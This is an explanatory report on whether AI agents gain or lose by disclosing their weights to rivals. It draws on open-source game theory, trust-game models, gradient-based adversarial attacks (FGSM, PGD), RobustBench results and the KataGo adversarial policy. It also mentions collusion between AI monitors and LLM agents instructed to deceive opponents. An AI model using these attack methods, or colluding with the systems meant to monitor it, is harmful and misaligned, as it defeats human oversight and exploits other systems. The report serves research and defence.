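# Whether disclosed neural network weights help an adversary more than a verifier

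## Why would an AI agent show its weights to a rival?

Open-source game theory is the study of games in which each player can read the other's decision procedure before acting. People rarely play such games because they can't hand over a readable copy of their own minds. An AI agent, a system that chooses its own actions to pursue a task, can at least hand over its weights. Since the 1980s, theorists have asked whether programs that read each other could reach deals that players who keep their reasoning private cannot.

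Most of that theory assumes code that somebody wrote in a programming language. The leading AI systems of the 2020s are neural networks, which run mostly on a very long list of numbers, called weights, produced by training. A rival can use the weights to check an agent's goals, but also to find situations in which the agent fails. Whether the agent is wise to show them depends on which of these uses they help more with.

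### What the file contains

A neural network turns input numbers into output numbers by way of intermediate ones. Take a toy network that decides whether an agent accepts a trade, given the payment p that the agent would receive and the cost c that it would bear, both in coins. The network computes two intermediate numbers:

h₁ = max(0, p − c)

h₂ = max(0, c − 10)

The network outputs h₁ + h₂ − 1, and the agent accepts if the output is above zero. For a payment of 8 and a cost of 5, h₁ is 3, h₂ is 0 and the output is 2, so the agent accepts. For a payment of 5 and a cost of 8, the output is −1, so the agent refuses.

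The *weights* are the learned numbers that, together with the architecture (the pattern of operations and connections), determine what a network computes. The toy has nine, three for each line of arithmetic: 1, −1 and 0 for h₁, then 0, 1 and −10 for h₂, then 1, 1 and −1 for the output. Real networks get their weights from training, which adjusts them a little at a time until the outputs score well. A large language model has billions of weights. The weights stay the same for every offer, but the *activations* change. These are the intermediate numbers, such as the 3 and the 0 above, that a network computes while processing a particular input.

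A party with *black-box access* to a network can only send inputs and see outputs. *White-box access* means having the weights, which lets the party run, inspect, retrain and differentiate the network. Differentiating it means calculating how the output changes when an input changes slightly.

An *adversary* uses what it learns about an agent to make the agent act against its owner's interest, while a *verifier* uses what it learns to decide whether to trust the agent with a deal. The toy agent's nine weights could help either one. At costs of up to ten coins, the agent accepts exactly those trades that earn it more than one coin, and a rival could send thousands of offers in that range without seeing anything odd. A rival that has the weights can see that h₂ pushes the output up once the cost passes ten, so it offers no payment for a cost of 12. Then h₁ is 0, h₂ is 2, the output is 1, and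 the agent gives away twelve coins for nothing. An honest partner could use the same weights to confirm that the agent seeks profit in ordinary trades. Either task takes about a minute because there are only nine weights to examine.

### Two agents that cannot check each other

The reason to show anything at all comes from the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose, once and without seeing the other's choice, to cooperate or to defect. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, uses these payoffs, with A's listed first:

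| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Either way, A gains one unit by defecting, and B loses two. B faces the same payoffs, so both defect and each gets 1, though each would have gotten 2 if both had cooperated. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither player gains by switching alone.

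Talking beforehand doesn't help, because A's promise to cooperate doesn't change the payoffs, and B knows it. The one-shot version of the game also rules out the usual remedies, which are reputation, repeated dealings and courts. Each side lacks a way to check, before it moves, what the other is going to do. The survey *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) treats the lack of credible commitment as a risk in its own right and lists "mutual simulation and transparency" among the research directions for dealing with it.

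### Programs that read each other

In one version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player submits a program to play on its behalf, and each program can read the other's source code before choosing. According to *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014), the economist Ken Binmore suggested in the 1980s that a game between machines could open with an exchange of the numbers that encode them. Binmore did not think this would make cooperation rational. In a passage the paper quotes, he also held that a rational player should be able to exploit an opponent's bad play, so the use of disclosure for attack was considered from the start.

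Others found that the exchange does permit cooperation. The simplest program that achieves it, which Barasz and colleagues call CliqueBot, cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two CliqueBots cooperate and get 2 each. If one player switches to any other program, the remaining CliqueBot defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. So neither player gains by switching. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz gave the name *program equilibrium* to this kind of stable outcome in a game where each player submits a program that can read the other's.

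CliqueBot is very brittle. Critch points out that two near-copies will defect on each other if one has an added comment in its code, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does, or if one is written in C++ and the other in Python.

This problem is worse for neural networks. A CliqueBot could be made of weights, since comparing two weight files doesn't require understanding either. But many different files can produce the same behaviour. Swapping h₁ and h₂ in the toy network reorders its nine numbers, yet the agent accepts and refuses exactly the same offers. Its behaviour also stays the same if we double the numbers that feed h₁ and halve the one that carries it to the output. Two separately trained agents would therefore almost never match number for number, however alike they were.

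A better program would base its choice on what the opponent does, however the opponent's code is written. FairBot, which Barasz and colleagues study, cooperates if and only if it can prove, in a fixed system of formal logic, that the opponent will cooperate with it. If the logic is sound, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so it can't be exploited.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other, though this result is less obvious. Each waits for a proof that the other will cooperate, so it may seem that both will search in vain and then defect. Critch reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, all of whom got the answer wrong at first. To see why the two cooperate, let p be the sentence "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". If a proof of p exists, FairBot will find it and cooperate, which makes p true. That reasoning relies only on FairBot's code,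 so the logical system can carry it out and prove "if p is provable, then p". Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, states that a system which proves a sentence of this form also proves p. Both programs therefore find a proof of p and cooperate.

Barasz and colleagues studied idealised agents that can search for proofs without limit. Critch adapted this work to programs that search only for proofs up to a certain length. If that limit is large enough, two such programs still cooperate, even if they share no code, as long as each cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other will.

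FairBot's weakness is that it also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everybody, scoring 2 when it could have scored 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore built PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself, since both protect themselves against defectors, and exploits the unconditional cooperator, which doesn't. It is both a verifier and an adversary, and it uses a single reading of the opponent's code for both purposes.

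### Merging instead of trading

The computer engineer Wei Dai suggested that AIs might go beyond cooperating in a single game and merge. Dai's *trade or merge?* (2008), posted on SL4, a mailing list for discussing advanced AI, begins with two corporations that want to work together. If they trade, they spend money on haggling and enforcing contracts, and they miss some deals because each knows things that the other doesn't. If they merge, they lose money because managers and staff have interests that differ from the company's. Dai argued that two AIs would face the same choice, but that merging would have much smaller drawbacks for them. They could build a third AI that pursues a weighted average of their two utility functions (a utility function gives each possible outcome a number for how much an agent values it) and transfer everything they own to it. The new AI would maximise something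 like wU + (1 − w)V, where U and V are the original AIs' utility functions and w is a weight they settle by bargaining. Neither would then need to police the other. Dai thought that a whole society of AIs might merge into one for this reason.

Each side would need to verify only that the new agent pursues the agreed mixture, and Dai remarked in passing that this looked much easier than establishing what code an existing AI is running. Disclosure by the original agents therefore seemed the harder option from the beginning, even to Dai, who popularized merging.

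Dai returned to the idea in 2019, in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*. In an example from the comments, country A would beat country B in a war with probability 0.9, and the war would cost each of them a trillion dollars. They could save the money by rolling a ten-sided die instead. But if nothing binds A to the result, A will attack when it loses the roll, which raises B's chance of being conquered from 90% to 99%. B is therefore better off refusing the die, but agents that can verify one another's intentions could accept it.

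In the same comments, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo objected to the assumption that AIs will have explicit utility functions to combine. Even if an advanced AI behaves as though it maximises something, he wrote, its utility function may be "somewhere within a neural network" in a form that is hard to write down. He added that AIs might find cooperation harder than people do, because software that can copy itself anywhere may be able to break an agreement and disappear, which is difficult for a person with a body.

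Dai answered that nobody needs to write the function down. It would be enough to isolate the parts of each network that encode it, then train a new system on a weighted average of their outputs. He granted that deciding how much weight each side's values should get would probably require each side to look inside the other's network. Dai also suggested that if an agent's values were too tangled up with the rest of it to be separated, AIs with separable values would outcompete it, because they could merge and it couldn't.

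This last step is weak because it is only a prediction about which designs win in the long run. It does not help two agents that deep learning has already produced and that want a deal now. Ngo's point still holds for them, and their merger has to wait until somebody can find a goal inside a network. That is a problem for *interpretability*, the methods that explain a network's behaviour from its weights and activations. Jonathan Paulson put the doubt more bluntly in *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?* (2023), a question on the forum LessWrong, where he wrote that AIs reading each other's source code sounded to him like humans coordinating by looking at each other's MRI scans.

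### The dispute between Hotz and Yudkowsky

The same disagreement surfaced in public in August 2023, when George Hotz, a programmer who made his name as a hacker, debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-author of the FairBot paper who is best known for arguing that superhuman AI would probably wipe out humanity. Yudkowsky argued, in part, that superintelligent AIs would cooperate with one another and leave humans out. In *Yesterday I debated Eliezer Yudkowsky*, published as geohot, Hotz wrote that the crux was whether AIs will look more like formal systems or like "inscrutable weight matrices", and he expected them to look like the matrices more or less forever. He accepted that the theorists had shown cooperation to be possible for their idealised agents, but he could not see how practical AIs would prove such things about each other, and he was 99% sure that two complex systems with limited time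 could not. He also objected that the theory gives each player read access to the other's source code, which is the last thing he would want to hand over in a negotiation.

Yudkowsky did not accept this picture of the matrices. He replied that almost anything can look inscrutable to a human, and that he expected systems of the present kind to improve until they could rewrite themselves into something else. He argued that superintelligences would have strong reasons to escape mutual defection and would be clever enough to do so. *George Hotz vs Eliezer Yudkowsky AI Safety Debate*, an account posted on LessWrong, reports that he compared superintelligences to suns and humans to planets, and that he expects superintelligences to coordinate once enough of them exist.

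Hotz was too confident about time limits, since Critch had proved seven years earlier that programs with bounded searches can cooperate. But Hotz had the stronger argument about networks. Yudkowsky's argument rests on motive and ability, and it names no method by which one network could establish anything about another. Specialists in program equilibrium share this worry. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, note that when the opponent is a large neural network it "may be difficult or impossible to prove things about its output". They turn to programs that run the opponent and respond to what it does, which requires a working copy but no understanding of how it works. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), who train agents for multiplayer games, argue in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* that feeding one network's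 weights into another takes too much computation and has no clear meaning. They had their agents express their strategies as ordinary source code instead, which a language model can read.

Recent theory suggests that agents could gain from disclosing their weights if the obstacle can be overcome. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) counts model weights among the things players might disclose to each other. It also allows for partial transparency, in which each program receives only a probability distribution over what its opponent might be. In the paper's Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, more transparency led to more cooperation. The paper treats this as a danger, because the cooperation it considers is collusion between AIs that are supposed to monitor each other. But its theory centres on short programs that a proof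 system can reason about, which are very different from a network with billions of weights.

Hotz's complaints seem to conflict. If a weight file is as inscrutable as he thinks, a negotiator should lose little by giving it away. Both complaints can be right only if a rival can exploit a network that it does not understand. The toy network hints at how that might happen. Finding the twelve-coin offer took some arithmetic on the output, but no theory of the agent's *goal*, meaning what its choices tend to bring about across situations, including those in which nobody has tested it. A verifier needs such a theory, and has to derive it from a file that, even if genuine, an adversary can use just as readily. Does the verifier or the adversary gain more from it?

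## When does disclosure pay?

A rival with only black-box access can already evaluate or exploit an agent to some extent, so the effect of disclosure depends on how much the weights add to each use. The agent loses little more by disclosing its weights if an adversary could already break it with a few dozen ordinary inputs. It also gains little if a week of testing would have satisfied a verifier.

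Weights could, in principle, overcome a limit of testing. Duclaux and colleagues consider players who can always swap their program for one that looks the same to the opponent but acts differently. They prove that if both players can do this, the stable outcomes (leaving aside players who randomise) are those of the ordinary game, whatever else the players see of each other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that means mutual defection. Their example is black-box testing, where a player whose program passes a set of tests can still change what the program does on every other input. Testing therefore deters cheating only if the real situation looks just like a test. The weights also determine what an agent does on inputs that nobody has tried, such as the twelve-coin offer to the toy agent.

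### An illustration with numbers

The numbers in this example are invented only to show how the two uses of the weights affect the decision. Agent A wants a deal with agent B. After testing A from outside, B thinks A is 60% likely to be trustworthy, meaning that A would keep its side of the deal. B gains 1 from a deal with a trustworthy A and loses 9 with an untrustworthy one. If p is the probability that A is trustworthy, B's expected gain is p − 9(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above 0.9. At 0.6, B would lose 3 on average, so it refuses.

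A then offers its weights, and B runs a check on them that A either passes or fails. Suppose that a trustworthy A passes 95% of the time. B also has to know the *false pass rate*, f, which is the share of untrustworthy agents that the check wrongly clears. By Bayes' rule, B's trust in an agent that has passed is

(0.6 × 0.95) / (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × f) = 0.57 / (0.57 + 0.4f)

This reaches 0.9 only if f is at most about 0.16. B starts with odds of 1.5 to 1 that A is trustworthy and needs odds of at least 9 to 1, so a pass must multiply the odds by at least six. Trustworthy agents must therefore pass at least six times as often as untrustworthy ones. Since trustworthy agents pass with probability 0.95, f can be at most 0.95 divided by six.

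For a trustworthy A, the deal is worth 10. A thinks there is a 0.3 chance that B is hostile. If B is hostile, having the weights raises its chance of a successful attack by 0.5, and a successful attack reduces A's payoff by 20. Disclosure therefore lowers A's expected payoff by 0.3 × 0.5 × 20 = 3. If B's check is good enough, A passes with probability 0.95 and gets the deal, which adds 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 to its expected payoff. If the check isn't good enough, B refuses the deal even when A passes, and A is left with the expected loss of 3.

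| False pass rate | B's trust after a pass | Does B accept? | A's expected gain from disclosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.78 | No | −3 |
| 0.20 | 0.88 | No | −3 |
| 0.15 | just over 0.90 | Yes | 6.5 |
| 0.05 | 0.97 | Yes | 6.5 |

A gains nothing if the false pass rate falls from 0.40 to 0.20, even though that would be real progress in checking agents, but gains 9.5 if the rate then falls to 0.15. The harm from adversaries has no such threshold. A loses another 0.6 for each 0.1 increase in the chance of a successful attack, starting with the first. This is because an adversary can use a single weakness, while B can't sign until its overall confidence in A is high enough. So while checks are poor, disclosure only hurts A, even if B learns a lot from the weights.

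A should disclose if it thinks there is at least about a one in three chance that B's check meets B's standard, because it stakes 3 to win 9.5. If a hostile B never honours the deal, A's return falls to 0.7 × 9.5, or 6.65, which is still more than 3. With the other numbers unchanged, disclosure is no longer worthwhile, even with a good check, if A would lose more than about 63 from a successful attack.

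The size of B's possible loss matters just as much. If B had only 1 to lose, it would need to be 50% confident in A. It already is, so it would accept without seeing the weights, and A would lose 3 by disclosing them unnecessarily. If B had 99 to lose, it would accept only if the check's false pass rate were about 0.014 or lower. Disclosure is useful for deals in between, which are too risky for B to accept on its existing information but which an available check could make acceptable.

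This also makes the threshold a little less sharp. Without any check, B can risk losing up to 1.5 for each 1 it stands to gain. A check with a false pass rate of 0.40 raises that limit to about 3.6, and one with a rate of 0.05 raises it to 28.5. So a mediocre check has some value if A and B can find a smaller deal to make, but none for the deal in the example, where B must risk 9 or decline.

### When one player can look inside the other

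In the illustration, A is either trustworthy or not, whatever B does. But an agent that knows somebody may read it has a reason to behave differently. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) compares such an agent to a man whose friend reads his body language so well that she would notice him starting to plan to deceive her. It also reported that "very little game theory research" had worked out what happens between two agents when one is partly or fully transparent to the other.

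In the main example of *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023), Alice has $100,000 in savings and considers letting an AI from a company called Bobble manage it. If the AI cooperates, it makes a profit of $50,000, which Alice and Bobble split. If it defects, Bobble takes all $150,000. Alice expects this and keeps her money in the bank, so neither side makes anything.

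Bobble then shares the AI's source code. For $7,000, Alice can hire a programmer to run the AI in a sandbox and find out what it's going to do. It isn't stable for Alice to check every time and Bobble to cooperate every time, because Alice could save the $7,000 by trusting Bobble blindly, and then Bobble would do better by stealing. In the cooperative equilibrium, Bobble defects 7% of the time, and Alice pays for the check five times out of six and otherwise trusts blindly. On average, Alice is $16,250 better off than if she had walked away, and Bobble is $25,000 better off.

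Cheaper checks make the disclosed agent more honest, even though the verifier checks no more often. Alice is willing to mix checking and blind trust only if both earn her the same amount. Checking costs her $7,000, and blind trust costs her $100,000 whenever Bobble defects, so the two are equal when Bobble defects 7% of the time. If a check cost $1,000, Bobble would defect 1% of the time. Alice would still check as often as before, because her rate of checking only has to make theft unprofitable for Bobble, and Bobble's payoffs wouldn't have changed.

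Kovařík and colleagues prove that this holds widely. In any game where the only obstacle to cooperation is a lack of trust in the player who might be simulated, simulation creates an equilibrium that is better for both players if it takes few enough resources, apart from some special cases involving ties. But in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, only the simulator can benefit. For example, if A has to pick a number that B is trying to guess, A is worse off if B can read its code.

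Disclosure can even hurt both parties by letting one simulate the other. Suppose two people can start a business together that will earn each of them 100. One keeps the profits behind a four-letter password. The other could try to guess it and steal the money, but would almost certainly fail and go to jail. Without simulation, they start the business and nobody steals. If the potential thief can easily simulate the password holder, however, the thief can learn the password in advance. The password holder foresees this and declines to start the business, so neither earns the 100.

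In some games, being readable is also an advantage in itself. If A can show B that it will be stubborn, B's best response may be to give in, and B would then have been better off unable to look. The illustration above includes neither displays of stubbornness nor theft of secrets, because in it the only benefit of disclosure is trust and the only harm is attack.

### When the reader learns only the odds

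Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that a simulation reveals exactly what the other player will do, including the outcome of any random choice it makes. That assumption is too strong for many neural networks. A language model usually picks its words at random, and its weights determine only the probabilities. Someone who has the weights can learn how often the model would defect, but not necessarily whether it will defect this time.

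Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024), in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, show that this difference can prevent the deal. In their version of the trust game, Alice can lend Bob $100,000. She gains $20,000 if his robot cooperates and loses the $100,000 if it defects. For $2,000 she can learn the probability that the robot cooperates. If she looks, Bob doesn't need a robot that always cooperates, because she would still lend to him if it cooperated 99% of the time. He can keep lowering the probability to about 83%, where lending gains her nothing on average. She then can't earn back the $2,000, so she doesn't look. Without that check, Bob has no reason to use a cooperative robot, so Alice doesn't lend. They prove that the same failure occurs in every game where the robot sees Alice's move before making its own.

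Cooperation returns if Alice can trust Bob partially. Suppose she can also lend on safer terms, gaining $10,000 if the robot cooperates and losing $25,000 if it defects. Bob now has to keep the robot's cooperation rate at about 88%, because below that Alice would switch to the safer terms and he would earn less. At 88%, full trust earns her nearly $6,000 on average, which is more than the cost of looking. So there is an equilibrium in which she sometimes pays to look and both sides profit, though Bob still occasionally sends a robot that always defects. Smaller deals also made the mediocre check useful in the illustration above.

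Showing the reader only the odds can also protect the agent that discloses. In rock-paper-scissors, a robot that plays each move a third of the time gives the reader no advantage if the reader sees only those probabilities, but it loses every round to a reader who can predict the random draw. The 2024 paper finds that where cooperation depends on the simulated player keeping some privacy, both sides can do better when the reader sees less. By the same reasoning, the business partner with the password could disclose a program that draws the password at random later. The paper also proves that working out whether simulation helps in an arbitrary game is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient general method for doing so.

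### More transparency, more cooperation?

Duclaux and colleagues found that more transparency led to more cooperation when eight short programs played the Prisoner's Dilemma in every pairing. Each program received only probabilities for which of the eight its opponent was. It cooperated if there was a high enough probability that its opponent was one it would cooperate with if the opponent's identity were certain. The probability required was the program's level of caution. Transparency ranged from 0, where the program received no information about which opponent it had, to 1, where the opponent was fully identified.

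With caution set at 0.8, mutual defection was the only stable outcome at a transparency of 0.47, but a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared at 0.48. The researchers also simulated populations in which programs that score well become more common, and all of them reached full cooperation at 0.48. More cautious programs needed more transparency. Programs with a caution level of 0.5 needed a transparency of only 0.14, while those that demanded certainty needed full transparency. These figures come from signals based on how similarly two programs behave. Signals based on how similar their code looks gave different thresholds but the same pattern.

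The jump from no cooperation to full cooperation between transparency levels of 0.47 and 0.48 is weaker support for the threshold in the illustration than it seems. Each program already applies a cut-off to its own beliefs, and with only eight programs the shift is bound to be abrupt. The clean threshold also depends on an assumption about how long a proof must be to show that a search for some other proof will fail, which is an unsolved problem in logic. Under either that assumption or its opposite, programs in this setting cooperate fully when transparency is high enough, but under the opposite assumption, full cooperation also comes and goes at low transparency when caution levels are higher.

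Partial transparency also brings back something like the false pass rate. Duclaux and colleagues point out that a program like FairBot loses its guarantee against exploitation once it has only probabilities about its opponent, since the real opponent may be one to which it assigned a low probability.

### The attack that these models leave out

None of this theory lets the reader search for an input that makes the disclosed agent act against its owner's interest, as a hostile B does in the illustration. Alice learns what Bobble's AI will do and picks her best reply from a short list of moves. She can't send the AI a strange message that makes it transfer Bobble's money to her. The password thief comes closest, but he steals a secret the program holds and never causes it to make a mistake. Duclaux and colleagues include programs that exploit gullible opponents, but their list of eight is fixed,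 so nobody can study a program and write a new one to beat it.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, come closer to a real search. They had agents built on the language model Kimi-K2 write Python programs to play repeated games against each other. Before each round, an agent could read the program its opponent had used in the previous round and rewrite its own in response. The agents instructed to deceive made the most attempts at exploitation and were the only ones to use feints, but they didn't substantially outscore their opponents.

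This is mildly encouraging for disclosure, but it doesn't carry over well to weights. The victim could rewrite its program after every round, which is much easier with a page of Python than with a trained network. Both sides could also understand the code they were reading. In a separate test of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the best model, o4-mini, predicted correctly about 88% of the time whether a program would keep cooperating with a partner that always cooperates. It was still right 84% of the time after the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner themselves contrast such code with "opaque neural weights". The agents were also far weaker than the best systems of late 2026, so their failure to profit from deception is weak evidence of what a stronger attacker could do.

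The assumptions in the models of simulation favour disclosure even more. In the illustration's terms, Alice's check has a false pass rate of zero, because the simulation is always right, and the code adds nothing to her chance of breaking Bobble's AI. The proofs that disclosure helps in trust games are sound, but they show only that transparency would help two agents if verification were perfect and attack impossible. Where disclosure hurts in the theory, as with the password, the result if anything understates the harm of disclosing weights, since a real reader could both steal the secret and look for mistakes.

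Putting the missing attack back into the trust game shows how much it could matter. Sharing the code earns Bobble $25,000. If, as before, there is a 0.3 chance that Alice is hostile and the code raises her chance of a successful attack by 0.5, sharing stops paying once an attack would cost Bobble more than about $167,000. That is more than all the money in the game, so Bobble should still share if only Alice's account is at risk. But a company like Bobble would run copies of the same AI for many customers. An input that breaks one copy would probably break the others too, and the loss could then be many times what Bobble could earn from Alice.

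## How much do weights help an adversary?

The illustration used an invented figure of 0.5 for how much A's weights raise a hostile B's chance of a successful attack. The true figure could be close to 0 or close to 1. To count towards it, B has to use its copy of A to find something, such as an input or a way of playing, that also works against the original. Retraining the copy doesn't count, because it doesn't change the real A.

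### Following the gradient

An *adversarial input* is an input, found by search, that makes a network give a wrong or harmful output. Attackers usually search using the *gradient*, which lists how fast the output rises as each input number rises. Anyone with the weights can compute the whole gradient in one backward pass through the network, which takes about as much computation as running the network a few times. The attacker then nudges each input number in the direction that moves the output closer to the one they want.

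Suppose a network adds up 1,000 inputs, each multiplied by a weight of either 0.1 or −0.1, and answers yes if the total is above zero. The gradient of this sum is the list of weights. An attacker who knows the weights can raise every input with a positive weight by 0.05 and lower every input with a negative weight by the same amount. Each shift adds only 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 to the score, but all 1,000 together add 5. This is enough to raise a score of −2 to 3, which changes the answer from no to yes.

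Random shifts of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by 0.005 × √1,000, or about 0.16, which is some thirty times less than aimed shifts would move it. That is why a network can cope with random noise and still fail when somebody aims the noise. The difference grows with the number of inputs, because the effect of aimed shifts grows in proportion to that number and the effect of random shifts only in proportion to its square root.

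For a real network, the one-step version of this attack is the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x), y))

Here x is the input, f(x) is the network's output, y is the right answer and L is the loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is. ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Taking its sign keeps only the direction of each entry, and ε is the most that any entry of x may change, 0.05 in the example.

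Real networks aren't simple sums, so the gradient changes as the input moves, and one big step can miss. *Projected gradient descent* takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each:

δₜ = proj(δₜ₋₁ + α · sign(∇L(f(x + δₜ₋₁), y)))

The total change after t steps is δₜ, the size of each step is α, and "proj" pulls any entry that has moved by more than ε back to that limit. The method is called descent because climbing the loss, as the attacker does, is the same as descending its negative. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) credits the one-step attack to Ian Goodfellow and colleagues in 2014 and the repeated one to Aleksander Madry and colleagues in 2017. In the paper's experiments on small photographs, where each colour value runs from 0 to 255, the attack moves values in steps of 2 and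 by at most 8 in total.

A gradient only describes how the output changes near one input. In the toy trading network, an offer of 5 coins for a cost of 8 makes both intermediate numbers zero, and small changes to the offer leave the output at −1, so the gradient is zero and doesn't show the attacker which way to move. If the attacker starts from no payment and a cost of 11, the gradient points towards higher costs, and one step leads to the offer that costs the agent 12 coins. Attackers therefore repeat the search from many starting points, which is easy if they have their own copy of the network.

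### How well the best defences hold up

The standard defence is *adversarial training*, in which developers attack the network while they train it and teach it the right answers to the attacked inputs. In symbols, they look for weights θ that minimise

average over (x, y) of [ max over allowed δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on whatever the attack produces. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a training step with a ten-step attack takes about nine times as much compute as a normal one.

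*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) keeps a ranked list of defended image classifiers and measures how often each one still gives the right answer under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. The two best-known tests use CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes such as frogs and trucks, and ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes. The last column below is calculated from the two before it.

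| Classifier | Most a colour value may change (of 255) | Accuracy on normal images | Accuracy under attack | Right answers that the attack overturns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 8 | 94.78% | 0% | all |
| CIFAR-10, best defended | 8 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 21% |
| ImageNet, undefended | 4 | 76.52% | 0% | all |
| ImageNet, best defended | 4 | 78.62% | 59.68% | 24% |

Bartoldson and colleagues have held the CIFAR-10 record since 2024. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counted 98 defended networks on RobustBench's main CIFAR-10 list, none published after 2024. It also reports 75.28% for one of them, while Croce and colleagues list the same network at 73.10%, so the record could be a point or two higher than the table shows. Someone may also have built a better defence since 2024 without submitting it to RobustBench.

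Progress had slowed by then anyway. The defence that Madry's group published scores 44.04% on the RobustBench list, the best network of late 2020 scored 65.87%, and the top score rose by about eight points over the next four years. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to many training runs and predicted that, with more data and bigger networks, scores would level off near 90%. Reaching human level that way would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 top-end chips. The plateau is partly due to the test. In a small study, people also scored about 90%, because roughly one attacked image in ten no longer matched its label.

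An agent could harden itself before it shows anyone its weights, but hardening lowers accuracy. Bunzel found that the defended ImageNet networks were, on average, 8.5 percentage points less accurate on normal images than undefended networks of the same design. The scores in the table also hold only for tiny changes to the input. The benchmark's rules limit these changes to 8, but no such limit applies in a negotiation, where the rival can send any message it likes.

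Obscuring the gradients doesn't solve the problem either. Croce and colleagues exclude defences that have zero gradients, add randomness or run an optimisation loop for each input, because these often make gradient attacks harder without making the network much more robust.

### Seeing an opponent's activations

Attacking an agent is harder than attacking a classifier because the attacker usually can't edit the pixels the agent receives and can only act in the same world. The attacker also can't compute a gradient from the final score back through that world to its own moves. The usual solution is to train an *adversarial policy*, a way of playing that a second agent learns by practising against one fixed opponent until it exploits that opponent's mistakes.

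In *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022) asked whether seeing inside the opponent speeds this up. They used a football simulation in which each agent controls a team of eleven. They trained 20 target agents, froze them and trained four kinds of attacker against each. The first, a control, saw only the pitch. The second also saw the target's probabilities for its next action and its estimate of how well it was doing. The third saw the activations in the target's last layer before the decision, and the fourth saw all of this.

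All three informed attackers beat the control. The two with access to activations did as well after 5 million training steps as the control did after 50 million, and they were still ahead at the end. The probabilities show the attacker what the target is likely to do next. The target's estimate of its own prospects also helps, because in a zero-sum game the attacker's prospects are roughly the negative of the target's.

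Access to the internal state therefore cut the attacker's practice time by a factor of ten, without any gradients through the game. But the setting favored the attacker, because both sides saw the same pitch, and anyone who holds the weights can reproduce a target's activations only by feeding the copy the same inputs. In a negotiation, the agent may have private instructions or information, and a copy without them would give different activations.

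The gain was smaller in a second experiment, on GPT-2 small, a language model with 117 million parameters. Attackers that could see some of its activations learned faster how to make it produce toxic text than attackers that couldn't, but the two groups did about equally well by the end of training. To make an agent in a simple control task more robust, Casper and colleagues also trained it against attackers that could see its internals, but found no clear improvement over training it against attackers that couldn't. In these experiments, access to a model's internals helped attackers but didn't measurably help the defence, though the defence was tested on only one easy task.

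### The attack on KataGo

The best-known attack on an agent used no weights. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Go players take turns placing stones on a grid and try to surround more of the board than their opponent, capturing enemy groups along the way. KataGo's network proposes moves and estimates who is winning, and a search then looks ahead. KataGo's strength depends on the amount of search, measured in "visits" per move. At 4,096 visits, it is far stronger than the best humans.

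Wang and colleagues could run KataGo's network on any position and read the output, but could not look at the weights or compute gradients. They call this gray-box access. This report classes it as very generous black-box access, because they could make unlimited queries, including about positions that would never come up in a game. They trained their own network, starting from random weights, by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo. When their program looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, whereas an ordinary Go program would assume that its opponent plays as it does.

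Wang and colleagues' first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. Training it took 20 days on a single V100 graphics chip, about 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. The attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early, when the scoring rules for computer Go favoured the attacker. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games of a rematch.

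The researchers ran the whole procedure again on the repaired program and got a much better attack. The new attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and sometimes that estimate drops only one move before the capture. The attacker won all 1,048 games against the repaired KataGo playing without search. Against the unrepaired version, it won 97.3% of 1,000 games at 4,096 visits. In runs of 50 games each, it won 82% at a million visits and 72% at ten million, a setting at which KataGo takes over an hour per move on good home hardware.

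The adversarial program otherwise plays Go badly, and human amateurs beat it. It beats KataGo by exploiting a single mistake, which nobody had reported in the years since KataGo's release in 2019, even though KataGo had many users.

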